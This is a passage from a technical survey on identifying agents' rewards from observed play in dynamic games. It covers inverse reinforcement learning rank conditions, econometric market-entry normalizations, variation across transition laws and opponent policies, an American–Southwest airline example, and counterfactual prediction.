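Liao and colleagues state that the reward at step t is unique if and only if the log-odds equations have rank d at step t and every later step. Rank d at steps t and t + 1 is enough, because the reward at step t depends only on Q_t and V_{t+1}, and the algorithm calculates V_{t+1} from step t + 1 alone.

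### Why the full-rank condition cannot hold

There is a more serious problem with this condition. Probabilities over next states sum to one, so adding up the transition equation gives

φ(s,a,b)ᵀ z̄ = 1 for every s, a and b, where z̄ = Σ_s' z_t(s').

The weight vector z̄ therefore gives the constant function 1. Every row of the log-odds system is an average difference in features between two actions in the same state, so multiplying it by z̄ gives 1 − 1 = 0. Since z̄ is not zero, the system's rank is at most d − 1, so the condition for a unique reward can never hold under the assumption of linear transitions.

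A common way to satisfy the assumption shows why. Suppose there are d possible distributions over the next state, and each joint action in each state mixes them in known proportions. The features are these proportions, which sum to one, so adding the same constant c to every weight adds c to every action value and changes no choice.

The rank is at most d − 1, and when it reaches d − 1, each Q_t is unique up to a constant c_t. Adding c_t to Q_t shifts the soft values at that step by the same constant, so the reward at step t shifts by c_t − γc_{t+1}, with c_{T+1} = 0. The observer can then recover how the reward differs across states and joint actions within a step, but not its level. These constants do not affect behaviour in a game of fixed length.

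Richer features can leave more numbers free. Any function of the state alone that the features can represent also cancels from the log-odds. A separate feature for every combination of state and joint action makes any transition law linear, but leaves M[(A − 1)(B − 1) + 1] numbers free at each step, as in an unrestricted zero-sum game.

The confidence sets remain valid without full rank, but even with unlimited data, they cannot shrink to a single reward unless another restriction fixes the constants. Liao and colleagues assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, which would limit the constants, but they don't impose this limit on the weights in their sets.

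### Data requirements and results

Liao and colleagues bound the distance between the true and estimated reward sets after N recorded episodes, measured by the largest difference in any entry. The bound's main term is of order M(A + B)/√N, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the number of states M therefore requires about four times as many episodes for the same guarantee. The result assumes that players reach every state at every step with at least a fixed positive probability. A game that always starts in the same state violates this assumption at the first step.

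A second version of the method avoids the requirement by using maximum likelihood to fit a logit model with known features to each player's policy. Data from frequently visited states then help estimate behaviour in rarely visited ones. The error still shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but it is now an average over states, weighted by how often play reaches them.

This version requires suitable features for the policies as well as the rewards. In equilibrium, player 1's log-probabilities are linear in the reward features averaged over player 2's policy, plus a constant for each state. Because the observer doesn't know player 2's policy, choosing the policy features in advance relies on an additional assumption. The exception is when the features are separable, because the average then doesn't matter.

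Liao and colleagues tested the approach in simulated Markov games with four states, five actions per player, six steps, two features and a temperature of 2. They ran 100 repetitions at each sample size.

| Sample size | Mean error in rewards | Mean error in equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

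If errors shrank in proportion to 1/√N, ten times as much data would reduce them by a factor of 3.2. The policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7. Doubling the sample from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced the reward error by 8%, whereas the 1/√N rate would give 29%. Liao and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that their reward estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the truth. But the reward error may instead be levelling off above zero while predicted behaviour keeps improving.

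The missing constants could explain this pattern. The paper describes the features in this experiment as functions of the two actions only, with the same weights at every step. The rewards would then be the same in every state, and no action could affect future rewards. Each step would be a one-shot game whose action values include a constant for future rewards. The players' choices do not reveal this constant, so an error in it would remain in the estimated rewards however large the sample, but would not affect the predicted policies.

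## Normalizations and exclusion restrictions in the econometrics of dynamic games

The assumption of zero-sum rewards rarely fits firms that compete in a market, and assuming separable rewards would mean that a rival's presence cannot affect a firm's profit from being active. Economists therefore usually restrict which variables each firm's reward, or payoff, can depend on.

In econometrics, the standard application of dynamic games is market entry. In each period, firms outside a market decide whether to enter, and firms inside decide whether to leave. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2003), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, collected quarterly data on pubs, restaurants, coffeehouses, bakeries and carpenters in two Austrian towns between 1982 and 2002. They estimated profits from the firms' decisions and used the estimates to simulate a tax on entry.

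The noise in the firms' choices comes from private payoff shocks, such as an offer of a cheap lease. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, each firm's strategy depends only on its own shocks and the payoff-relevant state. Each strategy is a best response to the other firms' strategies. With Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities are a logit QRE.

### Linear equations and linear restrictions

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2007), in *Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games*, start from the fact that payoffs enter the equilibrium conditions linearly once the policies are known. The soft value satisfies

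V_i(s) = Σ_a π_i(a|s) [r̄_i(s,a) − λ_i log π_i(a|s) + γ Σ_s' P̄_i(s'|s,a) V_i(s')].

These are M linear equations in V_i, so V_i is a linear function of the payoffs. Substituting it into the log-odds conditions gives M(A − 1) linear equations in the firm's MAB payoffs. (The same approach works for other known shock distributions, with a different function of the choice probabilities in place of the log-odds.)

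The observer can then add linear restrictions, such as setting one payoff to zero or making two payoffs equal. The payoffs are unique when the combined system has rank MAB, which requires at least MAB − M(A − 1) restrictions.

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler suggest two sets of restrictions for games in which each firm has its own publicly observed state, such as whether it was active last period:

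- A firm's payoff does not depend on the other firms' states, given everyone's current actions.
- The payoff of one action, such as staying out of the market, is known for each value of the firm's own state and each joint action of the others.

The two restrictions are an exclusion restriction, which keeps rivals' states out of a firm's payoff, and a normalization, which fixes the payoff of a reference action. Suppose there are N firms with A actions each, and each firm's own state takes L values, so there are M = L^N joint states. The restrictions leave (A − 1)A^(N−1)L unknown payoffs for each firm, and its policy gives (A − 1)L^N equations. There are enough equations if L is at least A, though the rank condition must also hold.

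Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler assume a long record of one market, in which Markov-perfect play keeps the firms in the same equilibrium. An observer who pools data from several markets must also assume that firms play the same equilibrium in all of them.

### A variable that shifts only the rivals' behaviour

In *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Analysis of a Dynamic Discrete Game*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2009) show how the two assumptions work for logit shocks, using an argument that also covers continuous states.

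The observer first sets the payoff of the reference action to zero. As with a single agent, this determines the soft value and therefore the averaged reward r̄_i(s,a) of every other action. The observer then has to separate each average into payoffs against particular rival actions.

To do this, Bajari and colleagues split the state into s_i, which can affect firm i's payoff, and s_-i, which cannot. A rival's own costs might belong to s_-i. The averaged reward becomes

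r̄_i(s_i,s_-i,a) = Σ_b π_-i(b|s_i,s_-i) r_i(s_i,a,b).

If we hold s_i and a fixed and vary s_-i, the left side and the rivals' policy change, but the B payoffs on the right do not. Each value of s_-i therefore gives another equation for the same B unknowns. The equations have one solution if the rivals' policies at B of these values are linearly independent, which requires s_-i to take at least B values. This works like a regression in which r̄_i is the outcome, the rivals' action probabilities are the explanatory variables and the payoffs are the coefficients.

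With one rival and two actions, two values of s_-i can be enough. With four rivals, the observer needs at least 16 values. If payoffs depend only on how many of the four are active, five values can be enough.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two identical firms each choose whether to be active, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The state records which firms were active last period. There are four states and four joint actions, so each firm has 16 payoffs but only four equations, and identifying the payoffs requires twelve restrictions.

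We assume that, given its rival's current action, a firm's payoff does not depend on whether the rival was active last period. This removes eight unknowns. Setting the payoff of being inactive to zero removes the other four. The table shows play at one equilibrium and the averaged rewards an observer would infer under these assumptions.

| Firm last period | Rival last period | Chance firm is active now | Chance rival is active now | Averaged reward of being active |
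|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | 44% | 44% | −1.88 |
| Out | In | 16% | 93% | −2.86 |
| In | Out | 93% | 16% | 0.69 |
| In | In | 72% | 72% | −0.44 |

Let m be the payoff of a firm that stays in the market alone, and d its payoff if the rival is active too. The last two rows give

0.84m + 0.16d = 0.69,

0.28m + 0.72d = −0.44.

The solution is m = 1 and d = −1, up to rounding. The first two rows give −1 and −3 for a firm that has just entered, so the entry cost is 2 whether or not the rival is active. The observer did not assume that the two costs were equal.

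The method works because the rival's past affects its present behaviour. A rival that was out of the market last period must pay to enter, so it is less likely to be active. If firms could recover the whole entry cost on leaving, their past status would not affect their choices, and the two equations for each pair of payoffs would be identical.

A small shift in the rival's behaviour also magnifies errors in the estimated averaged rewards. To find the effect of competition on a potential entrant, the observer divides the difference between two averaged rewards by the change in the rival's probability of being active, here 0.49. An error of 0.1 in the difference becomes an error of 0.2 in the effect. If the rival's probability changed by only 0.05, the error would be 2.

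### What a zero exit value assumes

Suppose the firms in this market actually pay 12 to enter, mostly for a building, and receive 10 for the building when they leave. Setting the payoff of being inactive to zero also sets their exit value to zero. The table compares the true payoffs with those recovered under this normalization and with a third set of payoffs in which entry is free.

| | True payoffs | Exit value set to zero | Entry cost set to zero |
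|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Exit value | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Profit per period when alone | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Profit per period with a rival | 0 | −1 | −1.2 |

All three sets of payoffs produce exactly the same behaviour, whatever the rival's policy, because they differ by potential shaping that depends only on the firm's own status. For example, setting h to −10 for a firm that was active last period and to zero otherwise turns the true payoffs into those in the second column.

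If the true exit value is e, setting it to zero lowers the inferred entry cost by e and the inferred profit per period by (1 − γ)e. In the example, a firm that stays for another period delays receiving 10, which costs it 1 when γ = 0.9. The normalization subtracts this cost from the inferred profit. It recovers the effect of competition, a loss of 2, but wrongly implies that the firms lose money whenever both are active.

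In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) credit Aguirregabiria and Suzuki with showing that fixed costs, entry costs and exit values cannot be separated without such a normalization. They also stress that the choice of normalization can affect predictions about a changed market.

Assigning a payoff of zero to a firm that stays out of the market can be harmless, because adding a constant to every payoff does not affect behaviour. Once that payoff is fixed, also setting the payoff from leaving to zero assumes that the firm's assets are worthless on exit, which sale prices for buildings or equipment could show to be false. Hao and colleagues cite work by Kalouptsidi that used outside data on entry costs and exit values to avoid the normalization.

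The normalization also assumes that an inactive firm's payoff does not depend on its rival. This would be false if buildings sold for less when both firms left at once. The recovered payoffs would then depend on how often the rival had been leaving, and might not predict how the firm would respond if the rival behaved differently.

### Recovering the discount factor

The calculations so far take γ as known. In the two-firm example, an observer who assumes γ = 0 can fit the same play perfectly. The inferred entry cost is still 2, but the inferred profit is 3.03 when alone and 0.11 with a rival, instead of 1 and −1. The inferred effect of competition is 2.92 instead of 2, because the observer mistakes concern about future competition for a larger effect on current profit.

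Hao and colleagues report that most applied studies fix the discount factor γ between 0.9 and 0.99. They show that an observer can often infer γ from restrictions that economic theory already suggests. For a single agent, M suitable restrictions determine the payoffs for any assumed γ. An additional restriction usually holds only for some values of γ, so it helps identify γ. Each extra equality gives a polynomial equation in γ of degree at most M. Since γ = 1 is always a solution, at most M − 1 possible values remain below one, unless the equation holds for every γ.

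In Hao and colleagues' numerical example, one firm can enter or leave a market. Each of the eight states records a profit shifter, a cost shifter and whether the firm was active last period. The firm has 16 payoffs, and its behaviour gives eight equations. Hao and colleagues assume that the observer knows operating profit and that costs and the exit value do not depend on the profit shifter, and they set the payoff of staying out to zero. These assumptions add ten equations, for a total of 18, but the system has rank 14. The payoffs are therefore not unique, but the four redundant equations still identify the true discount factor, 0.95. If fixed costs and entry costs are also proportional to the cost shifter, the rank rises to 16 and the observer can recover every payoff without assuming an exit value.

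Inequalities can also narrow the range of γ. Hao and colleagues studied farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a crop's payoff does not fall when its market profitability rises. For fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, this assumption put the annual discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, below the values that most studies assume.

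For games, Hao and colleagues assume both that rivals' past actions are irrelevant and that rivals are exchangeable, meaning that a firm's payoff depends on how many rivals take each action, not which ones. Together, these assumptions can identify a separate discount factor for each firm, even if the exit value is unknown.

Suppose a market has three firms, and one of a firm's two rivals usually stays for years while the other soon leaves. Under exchangeability, either rival reduces the firm's current profit by the same amount, so which one is active matters to the firm only through its future profits. The difference between its responses to the two rivals therefore provides information about γ. With two actions and a state that records who was active last period, the firm's behaviour gives eight equations for six unknown payoffs, leaving two that can help determine γ. If the two rivals behave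 identically, those two equations repeat others and provide no information.

### Simultaneous moves and the number of restrictions

In discrete time, the number of joint actions, each with its own payoff, grows exponentially with the number of firms. If the number of states is fixed, the number of restrictions needed also grows exponentially, while the total number of equations for all firms grows only in proportion to the number of firms. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler draw the same contrast. In entry games, the number of states usually grows exponentially too, because the state records which firms are in the market.

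Different timing assumptions can avoid most of this growth. In the "time to build" models that Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe, a firm's investment affects profits only from the next period, so current profit depends on who is already in the market, not on what rivals are deciding now. Each firm then has MA payoffs instead of MAB, and M suitable restrictions are enough, as for a single agent. According to the survey, many applied studies do not make this assumption, because a firm may start trading in the same period it decides to enter.

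*Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) studies models in which firms get opportunities to act at random moments, so no two firms move at once. Competition affects the flow of profit in each state, while entry costs and exit values are one-off payoffs when a firm acts. When a firm chooses an action, it knows the current state and does not have to average over rivals' simultaneous actions.

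Blevins proves that 2M suitable restrictions per firm are enough, however many firms there are. Half of them are needed because the observer may not know how often a firm considers acting and decides to do nothing. If the observer knows how often firms consider acting, M restrictions per firm can be enough. The table compares the minimum numbers of restrictions for entry games with two actions, where the state records only which firms are in the market.

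| Firms | Discrete time, payoffs depend on rivals' current actions | Discrete time, payoffs depend only on state and own action | Continuous time, unknown rate of opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 56 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 992 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,047,552 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The continuous-time model needs fewer restrictions because it assumes that payoffs have a simpler form, so this advantage is only as reliable as the model's assumption about timing. The model also needs its own normalization, which sets the one-off payoff from doing nothing to zero.

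Blevins's two-firm example adds high and low demand, which gives eight states and requires 16 restrictions per firm. Assuming that entry costs and exit values do not depend on demand or the rival's presence gives six of these, three for entry and three for exit. Blevins counts seven, but the seventh would require entering and leaving to have the same one-off payoff. A constant rate of opportunities gives another seven, so three more restrictions are needed rather than two.

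Annual data create another difficulty because different continuous-time processes can produce the same changes from one year to the next. Blevins shows that the rules of the game can often rule out all but one of these processes, since each firm controls only its own entry and exit.

### Whether data can test an exclusion restriction

In the two-firm example, four payoffs fit the four equations exactly, so the data cannot show that the exclusion restriction is false. Suppose customers stay loyal to firms they used last period. The same play would then fit an incumbent whose profit does not depend on its rival's current action but is 1.12 lower if the rival was active last period. An observer who rules out a direct effect of the rival's past activity will conclude that current competition lowers the incumbent's profit by 2.

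Economists usually defend exclusion restrictions with knowledge of the market. Bajari and colleagues point out that in many models of competition, some of a rival's cost and demand shifters affect a firm's profit only through the rival's actions. The distance to a rival's own warehouse is a plausible example, but local wages are a poor one because they probably affect both firms' costs.

With one rival and two actions, the exclusion restriction can be partly tested if the rival's cost takes at least three values. The restriction implies that, with the firm's own state held fixed, the averaged reward of being active is a straight-line function of the rival's probability of being active. Two points always lie on a line, but three or more need not. If they don't, at least one assumption is wrong, though it could be the zero payoff, the discount factor or the shock distribution instead of the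 exclusion restriction. The test also misses a violation if the rival's cost directly changes the firm's profit in proportion to the change in the rival's probability of being active, because the points then stay on a line, but its slope gives the wrong effect of competition.

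## Observing several transition laws and several opponent policies

With an exclusion restriction, an observer compares states of one game in which the rivals behave differently but the agent's reward is the same. An observer who sees the same agent in several environments can get this kind of variation without assuming which variables affect the agent's reward.

The environments can differ in their transition laws or in the opponents' policies. Liu and Lin show that neither kind of variation can replace the other when rewards are unrestricted, because new transition laws remove ambiguity due to shaping and new opponent policies remove ambiguity about how the reward depends on the opponents' actions. Their paper is a preprint from September 2026, but the arguments for its two main lower bounds are short enough to check by hand.

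### What has to stay the same

Liu and Lin assume that the agent's reward, discount factor and noise distribution, including its temperature, are the same in every environment. Only the transition law, the opponents' policies and any payments known to the observer can change. If a firm's costs rise between two periods, an observer who combines data from both periods may attribute the change in the firm's behaviour to its rivals. Liu and Lin also assume that the observer knows the noise distribution and, for most results, the discount factor. Every player sees the state, and private shocks are independent across players.

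The opponents don't have to optimise, because only the policy they follow matters to the agent. Their policies might differ because a regulator taxes them, the game has several equilibria, or an experimenter scripts AI opponents. Liu and Lin prove that, near a well-behaved equilibrium, small payments to the players can produce any small change in the opponents' policies.

### Why each kind of variation is necessary

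As shown earlier, shaping leaves M numbers free under one transition law, however many opponent policies the observer sees. A second law changes the shaping term, so a reward change that had no effect on behaviour under the first law will usually have one under the second. For most pairs of laws, constants are the only shaping terms that cannot be detected under either law. An observer who places no restrictions on the reward therefore needs to see play under at least two transition laws.

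The minimum number of opponent policies comes from rewards g(s,b) that depend only on the state and the others' actions. Such a term has no effect under any transition law if its average under the opponent policy is the same in every state. There are MB numbers g(s,b), and equal averages across M states impose M − 1 conditions for each policy. After E policies, at least MB − (M − 1)E numbers remain free. Reducing this to one, the constant, requires

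E ≥ ⌈(MB − 1)/(M − 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is always at least B + 1, one more than the number of joint actions the others can take.

In the giving game, an observer who sees too few of player 2's policies can miss part of player 1's reward. The state records whether player 1 gave last time. Suppose player 1 values reciprocity and receives an extra x whenever player 2 does what player 1 did last time. If player 2 gives 80% of the time after a gift and 20% after none, it reciprocates 80% of the time in both states, so player 1 can't affect how often it receives x. The same is true if player 2 gives 60% of the time after a gift and 40% after none, so an observer who sees both policies still can't detect the taste for reciprocity. The observer can detect it by also seeing a third policy, under which player 2 gives 80% of the time after a gift and 40% after none. Player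 2 then reciprocates 80% of the time after a gift and 60% after none, which adds 0.9 × 0.2x to player 1's log-odds of giving at γ = 0.9.

How the opponent policies differ also matters. If each policy is the same in every state, a reward g(b) that depends only on the others' actions has the same average in every state under that policy, so we cannot recover g from any number of such policies.

Liu and Lin prove that two suitable laws and this minimum number of suitable policies are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the observer sees every combination of law and policy. The table shows how many free parameters remain in their two-state case with eight unknown payoffs when the environments differ in suitable ways.

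| Opponent policies observed | One transition law | Two transition laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

Observing three opponent policies under one transition law leaves only the shaping potential free. Observing two policies under two laws leaves two numbers free, the constant and one opponent-only reward, like the taste for reciprocity. Leaving only the constant free requires both three policies and two laws.

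The same numbers of environments can also be enough when the observer doesn't know the discount factor γ. In each environment, the experimenter has to pay the agent for its reference action, in known, randomly chosen amounts that vary by state. Liu and Lin construct environments in which these payments, however small, identify both the reward and γ with probability one.

### Restricting how the others matter

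Because B grows exponentially with the number of rivals, the required number of policies quickly becomes impractical. Liu and Lin therefore consider rewards of the form

r_i(s,a,b) = φ(b)ᵀθ(s,a),

where φ(b) is a known list of K features of the others' actions, including a constant. The weights θ(s,a) can differ freely across states and own actions. The minimum number of policies becomes ⌈(MK − 1)/(M − 1)⌉, with K in place of B.

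When K is less than B, one transition law can be enough because, as with separable rewards, a shaped reward usually no longer has the required form. For example, the observer can usually rule out shaped rewards if the reward is a sum of separate effects of each rival but the transition law depends on combinations of rivals. With only one law, however, the observer usually needs more policies. The table gives the minimum numbers for an agent with two actions, ten states and five rivals that are each active or inactive.

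| How the reward depends on the five rivals | Features, K | Policies needed with two laws | Policies needed with one law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | At least 2 |
| Through the number of active rivals, in a straight line | 2 | 3 | At least 4 |
| Each rival adds its own amount | 6 | 7 | At least 12 |
| Pairs of rivals can also matter jointly | 16 | 18 | At least 32 |
| In any way | 32 | 36 | No number is enough |

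The figures in the last column come from counting equations. Liu and Lin checked 47 smaller cases by computer, and in each the count was also sufficient.

If the reward doesn't depend on the others' actions, a second opponent policy can replace a second transition law, because it changes the agent's averaged transition law, as the traffic officer did for the driver.

Villin and Dimitrakakis create this variation by putting agents in different groups. If three agents play a two-player game in pairs, each agent meets two partners and may face two different averaged transition laws. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if an agent ignores the others' rewards, its play identifies its intrinsic reward up to a constant exactly when the two laws satisfy the single-agent rank condition. In an n-player game, one additional agent and three groups are enough for every agent to play in at least two groups.

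They claim the same result for agents that care about each other, if every agent meets the rank condition and the observer knows how much weight each puts on the others' rewards. The claim fails if every agent subtracts the average of the others' intrinsic rewards from its own. Adding the same function of the state to everyone's intrinsic reward then leaves every total reward unchanged, so no grouping can reveal that function.

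Fu and colleagues warned in 2021 that rewards learned from one set of players can produce undesirable behaviour with different players. Their reduction to single-agent problems guarantees that the observed play is approximately an equilibrium under the learned rewards, but not that those rewards can be used to predict how a player would respond to different opponents. For example, it could assign the party guest who enjoys the party only in company the rewards of the one who is indifferent to the other guest.

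Instead of collecting more environments, one can look for games whose structure makes the reward unique, which Fu and colleagues also do. Auctions are their main example. An auction's rules determine who wins and who pays for any set of bids, so a bidder's valuation can be the only unknown. In simulations, their method recovered accurate valuations under several common auction formats.

### Changes that no transition law can expose

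Some games don't allow enough variation in the transition law. In market-entry models, part of the state usually records which firms were active last period. The firms' current actions determine that part of the next state exactly, however demand or anything else evolves. If the potential h depends only on past actions, the shaping term is

h(last period's actions) − γh(this period's actions),

which is the same under every transition law of this kind. At least AB numbers therefore remain free, one for each combination of actions.

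These numbers include the ambiguity between entry costs and exit values, because the potential behind it depends only on whether the firm was active last period. Observing new demand conditions and new rivals therefore can't resolve it. In a related result, Liu and Lin prove that two transition laws in these models leave at least as many free numbers as there are values of the rest of the state, such as demand levels.

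### Transition laws that are too similar

The rank conditions assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that an observer with limited data can meet the single-agent rank condition and still learn a reward with the wrong sign.

In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each period in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the agent does. In the other, this probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two transition laws satisfy the rank condition for every positive β.

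At β = 0.04, the agent chooses this action 49.1% of the time in state 0. An agent with the opposite reward, −1 for each period in state 1, would choose it 50.9% of the time and behave identically everywhere else. The observer needs about 3,000 visits to state 0 before this difference is as large as two standard errors. Mistaking one reward for the other matters more in an environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, and always returns there one period after leaving. When in state 1, the agent with the true reward leaves 34% of the time, and the agent with the opposite reward 64%.

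Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two transition laws are by the principal angles between their sets of shaping terms. Each set is an M-dimensional subspace of reward space. Any two of them share the constants, so their first principal angle is always zero. The second is the smallest angle between the subspaces once the constants are set aside. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and in the example it shrinks towards zero with β.

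They prove that if a learned reward makes the observed behaviour in both environments optimal to within ε, then behaviour trained on that reward loses at most a constant times

ε / sin²(θ/2)

under any transition law, where θ is the second principal angle. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times as large. The constant is too large for the bound to be a practical guarantee. For logit play it includes a factor of exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible size of a reward. With R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound covers the worst case, and that better constants may be possible under further conditions.

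A reward learned from a single environment can also transfer approximately to a new one if the largest principal angle between the two transition laws is small. This happens when the transition probabilities are close.

Their simulations support the role of the angle. Two agents with the same reward moved around a grid, one with wind blowing north and the other with wind blowing east. When stronger wind made the two transition laws more different, the learned reward was closer to the true one, and agents trained on it did better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped around. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same angles to design sets of test environments in which rewards transfer either equally well between all pairs or much better between some pairs than others.

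### Opponents who behave too similarly

Opponent policies that are too close together also magnify errors, as in the two-firm market. For the party guest, one observed policy gave 0.5g + 0.5k = 1, where g and k are the gains from going when the other guest goes and when the other stays home. If the log-odds of going are 1.6 when the other guest goes 80% of the time, then 0.8g + 0.2k = 1.6, so g = 2 and k = 0. If the other guest's two policies were instead 50% and 51%, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the log-odds would change the estimate of g − k by 1.

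Joint effects are much harder to measure. Suppose two other guests each go about half the time, and the first guest gains an extra w only if both are there. To find w, the observer raises and lowers each of their probabilities by δ and compares the log-odds across the four combinations. w contributes 4δ²w to this comparison, whereas an effect v that depends on only one guest changes the log-odds by 2δv when that guest's probability moves from low to high.

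| Change in each guest's probability, δ | Visible part of a single guest's effect | Visible part of the joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2v | 0.04w |
| 0.01 | 0.02v | 0.0004w |

If the two guests could coordinate, they could arrive together more often without changing how often each one comes, and w would be easier to measure. In a logit QRE their choices are independent given the state, so they can't do this.

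Liu and Lin turn this into a general limit. Let η be the largest distance between any opponent's policy and a common baseline in any state, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Let d be the largest number of opponents whose actions can affect the reward jointly. Even if the environments determine the reward up to a constant, some change in the reward shifts the agent's log-odds by at most a constant times η^d times the size of the change.

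The proof uses a reward change that depends only on the joint actions of d opponents. It adds the same amount to the reward for each of the agent's actions, so it can affect behaviour only through the values of future states. Its average in each state is at most of order η^d, because it is built from products of d small deviations from the baseline. The transition law can multiply the effect by at most 2γ/(1 − γ). The limit therefore holds for any number of observed transition laws, however different they are.

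Sampling errors in the log-odds are proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so the observer needs a sample that grows as η^(−2d) to measure an effect of size η^d with a given precision. In the five-rival example, making the policies ten times more similar requires 100 times as much data if each rival adds its own amount to the reward, 10,000 times as much if pairs matter jointly, and ten billion times as much if the reward can depend on all five rivals in any way.

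Liu and Lin tested this in simulated entry games with one rival and 2,000 markets. They built confidence sets by testing each candidate reward directly against the observed choices and keeping those that the test did not reject. These sets remain valid in large samples even when the data contain little information about some rewards. The table shows lower bounds on the widths of their 95% intervals for the best-measured payoff differences of each kind.

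| Difference between rival policies, η | Width for a payoff that ignores the rival | Width for a payoff that depends on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 8.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The rank condition holds in every row. When the policies are 20 times closer together, the interval for the rival-dependent payoff is about 30 times wider, while the other interval hardly changes. The sets contained the true reward in 89% to 95% of the simulations, close to the intended 95%. With only 500 markets, coverage was lower in some designs, falling to 73% in a game with two rivals.

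### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin then examined whether real data contain enough variation. They used US airline records from 2016 to 2019 to study when American Airlines flies a route, with Southwest as its rival. The sample has 2,204 quarterly observations on 241 routes. Each state combines one of three demand levels with whether each airline flew the route in the previous quarter, which gives 12 states. American therefore has 48 unknown payoffs, one for each combination of the 12 states, its own two actions and Southwest's two actions.

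Liu and Lin obtained six environments by splitting the data into two periods and the routes into three groups by distance. These environments gave 72 equations, which determined 42 of the 48 directions in the payoffs.

The six missing directions follow from how the model defines the state. The estimated demand process does not depend on what the airlines do, so payoffs that depend only on demand never affect their choices, which leaves three numbers free, one for each demand level. Shaping based on who flew last quarter leaves four more, one for each combination of the two airlines' past actions. A constant belongs to both groups, so the total is six. The data therefore reached the highest rank that this model allows.

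Even so, they contained very little information about competition. Even the best-measured payoff difference that depends on Southwest had a 95% interval 52.7 logit units wide (a payoff in logit units is the payoff divided by the temperature). American's observed log-odds of flying spanned only 8.9 units across the sample. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much data. The test also did not reject a model in which American ignores Southwest.

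One reason is that Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, which left little variation in its behaviour. The median combination of state and environment had only eight observations, so sampling noise accounted for much of the apparent variation between environments. The measured η was 1.24, but correcting for this noise reduced it to 0.68. In three of the five ways that Liu and Lin grouped the data, Southwest's policies did not differ significantly more than they would by chance.

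Some of the remaining variation may not be useful either, because American's payoffs probably differed across the six environments. Jet fuel cost 36% more in the later period, and the distance groups contain different kinds of routes. Liu and Lin therefore present the exercise as a test of the data rather than an estimate of how Southwest affects American, and say that their intervals understate the uncertainty.

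## Predicting behaviour after the game changes

Limited data such as the airline records leave much of each reward undetermined, but an observer often only wants a counterfactual, such as how American would respond to a higher landing fee. A counterfactual is identified if every reward that fits the observed play gives the same prediction. This depends on what the observer doesn't know about the reward and on what changes in the game. The table shows when behaviour can still be predicted despite each kind of missing knowledge.

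| What the observer doesn't know | Others adopt a stated new policy | New transition law | New discount factor | Payment of a known amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping potential | Survive: shaping cancels against every opponent policy | Usually fail: the shaping term averages next states under the old law | Usually fail: the shaping term discounts at the old rate | Survive: the payment adds the same amount to every candidate reward |
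| Hidden dependence on the others' actions | Fail: the errors average to zero only under the old policy | Survive only if the others keep their policy | Survive only if the others keep their policy | Survive only if the others keep their policy |
| A constant | Survive: every action gains equally | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Scale | Survive: reward and temperature change together | Survive | Survive | Fail, unless the observer knows the temperature in units of the payment |

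"Hidden dependence" here means a reward change that averages to zero over the other players' observed actions, such as the party guest's attitude to company. The row for constants assumes the agent gets no new option with a fixed value, such as leaving the game for a known sum.

### Changes that a single agent faces

If two rewards r and r' fit a single agent's behaviour equally well, r' is r plus a shaping term with some potential h. If the agent then receives a known payment for some action, the observer adds it to both rewards. The rewards still differ by the same shaping term, so they predict the same new behaviour.

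A change in the transition law from P to P̃ is different. The shaping term that would now cancel uses P̃, so r' predicts the same behaviour as r with an error added:

γ Σ_s' [P̃(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] h(s').

If the discount factor changes to γ̃ instead, the error is (γ̃ − γ) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) h(s'). This is why the driver who likes choosing North and the driver who likes being there behave alike in the original game but differently under a new transition law or discount factor.

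Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, studied models in which the data cannot separate fixed costs, entry costs and exit values. They were among the first to prove that, in infinite-horizon models, one can predict the effect of adding a known amount to a firm's payoffs, but generally not the effect of changing the transition law.

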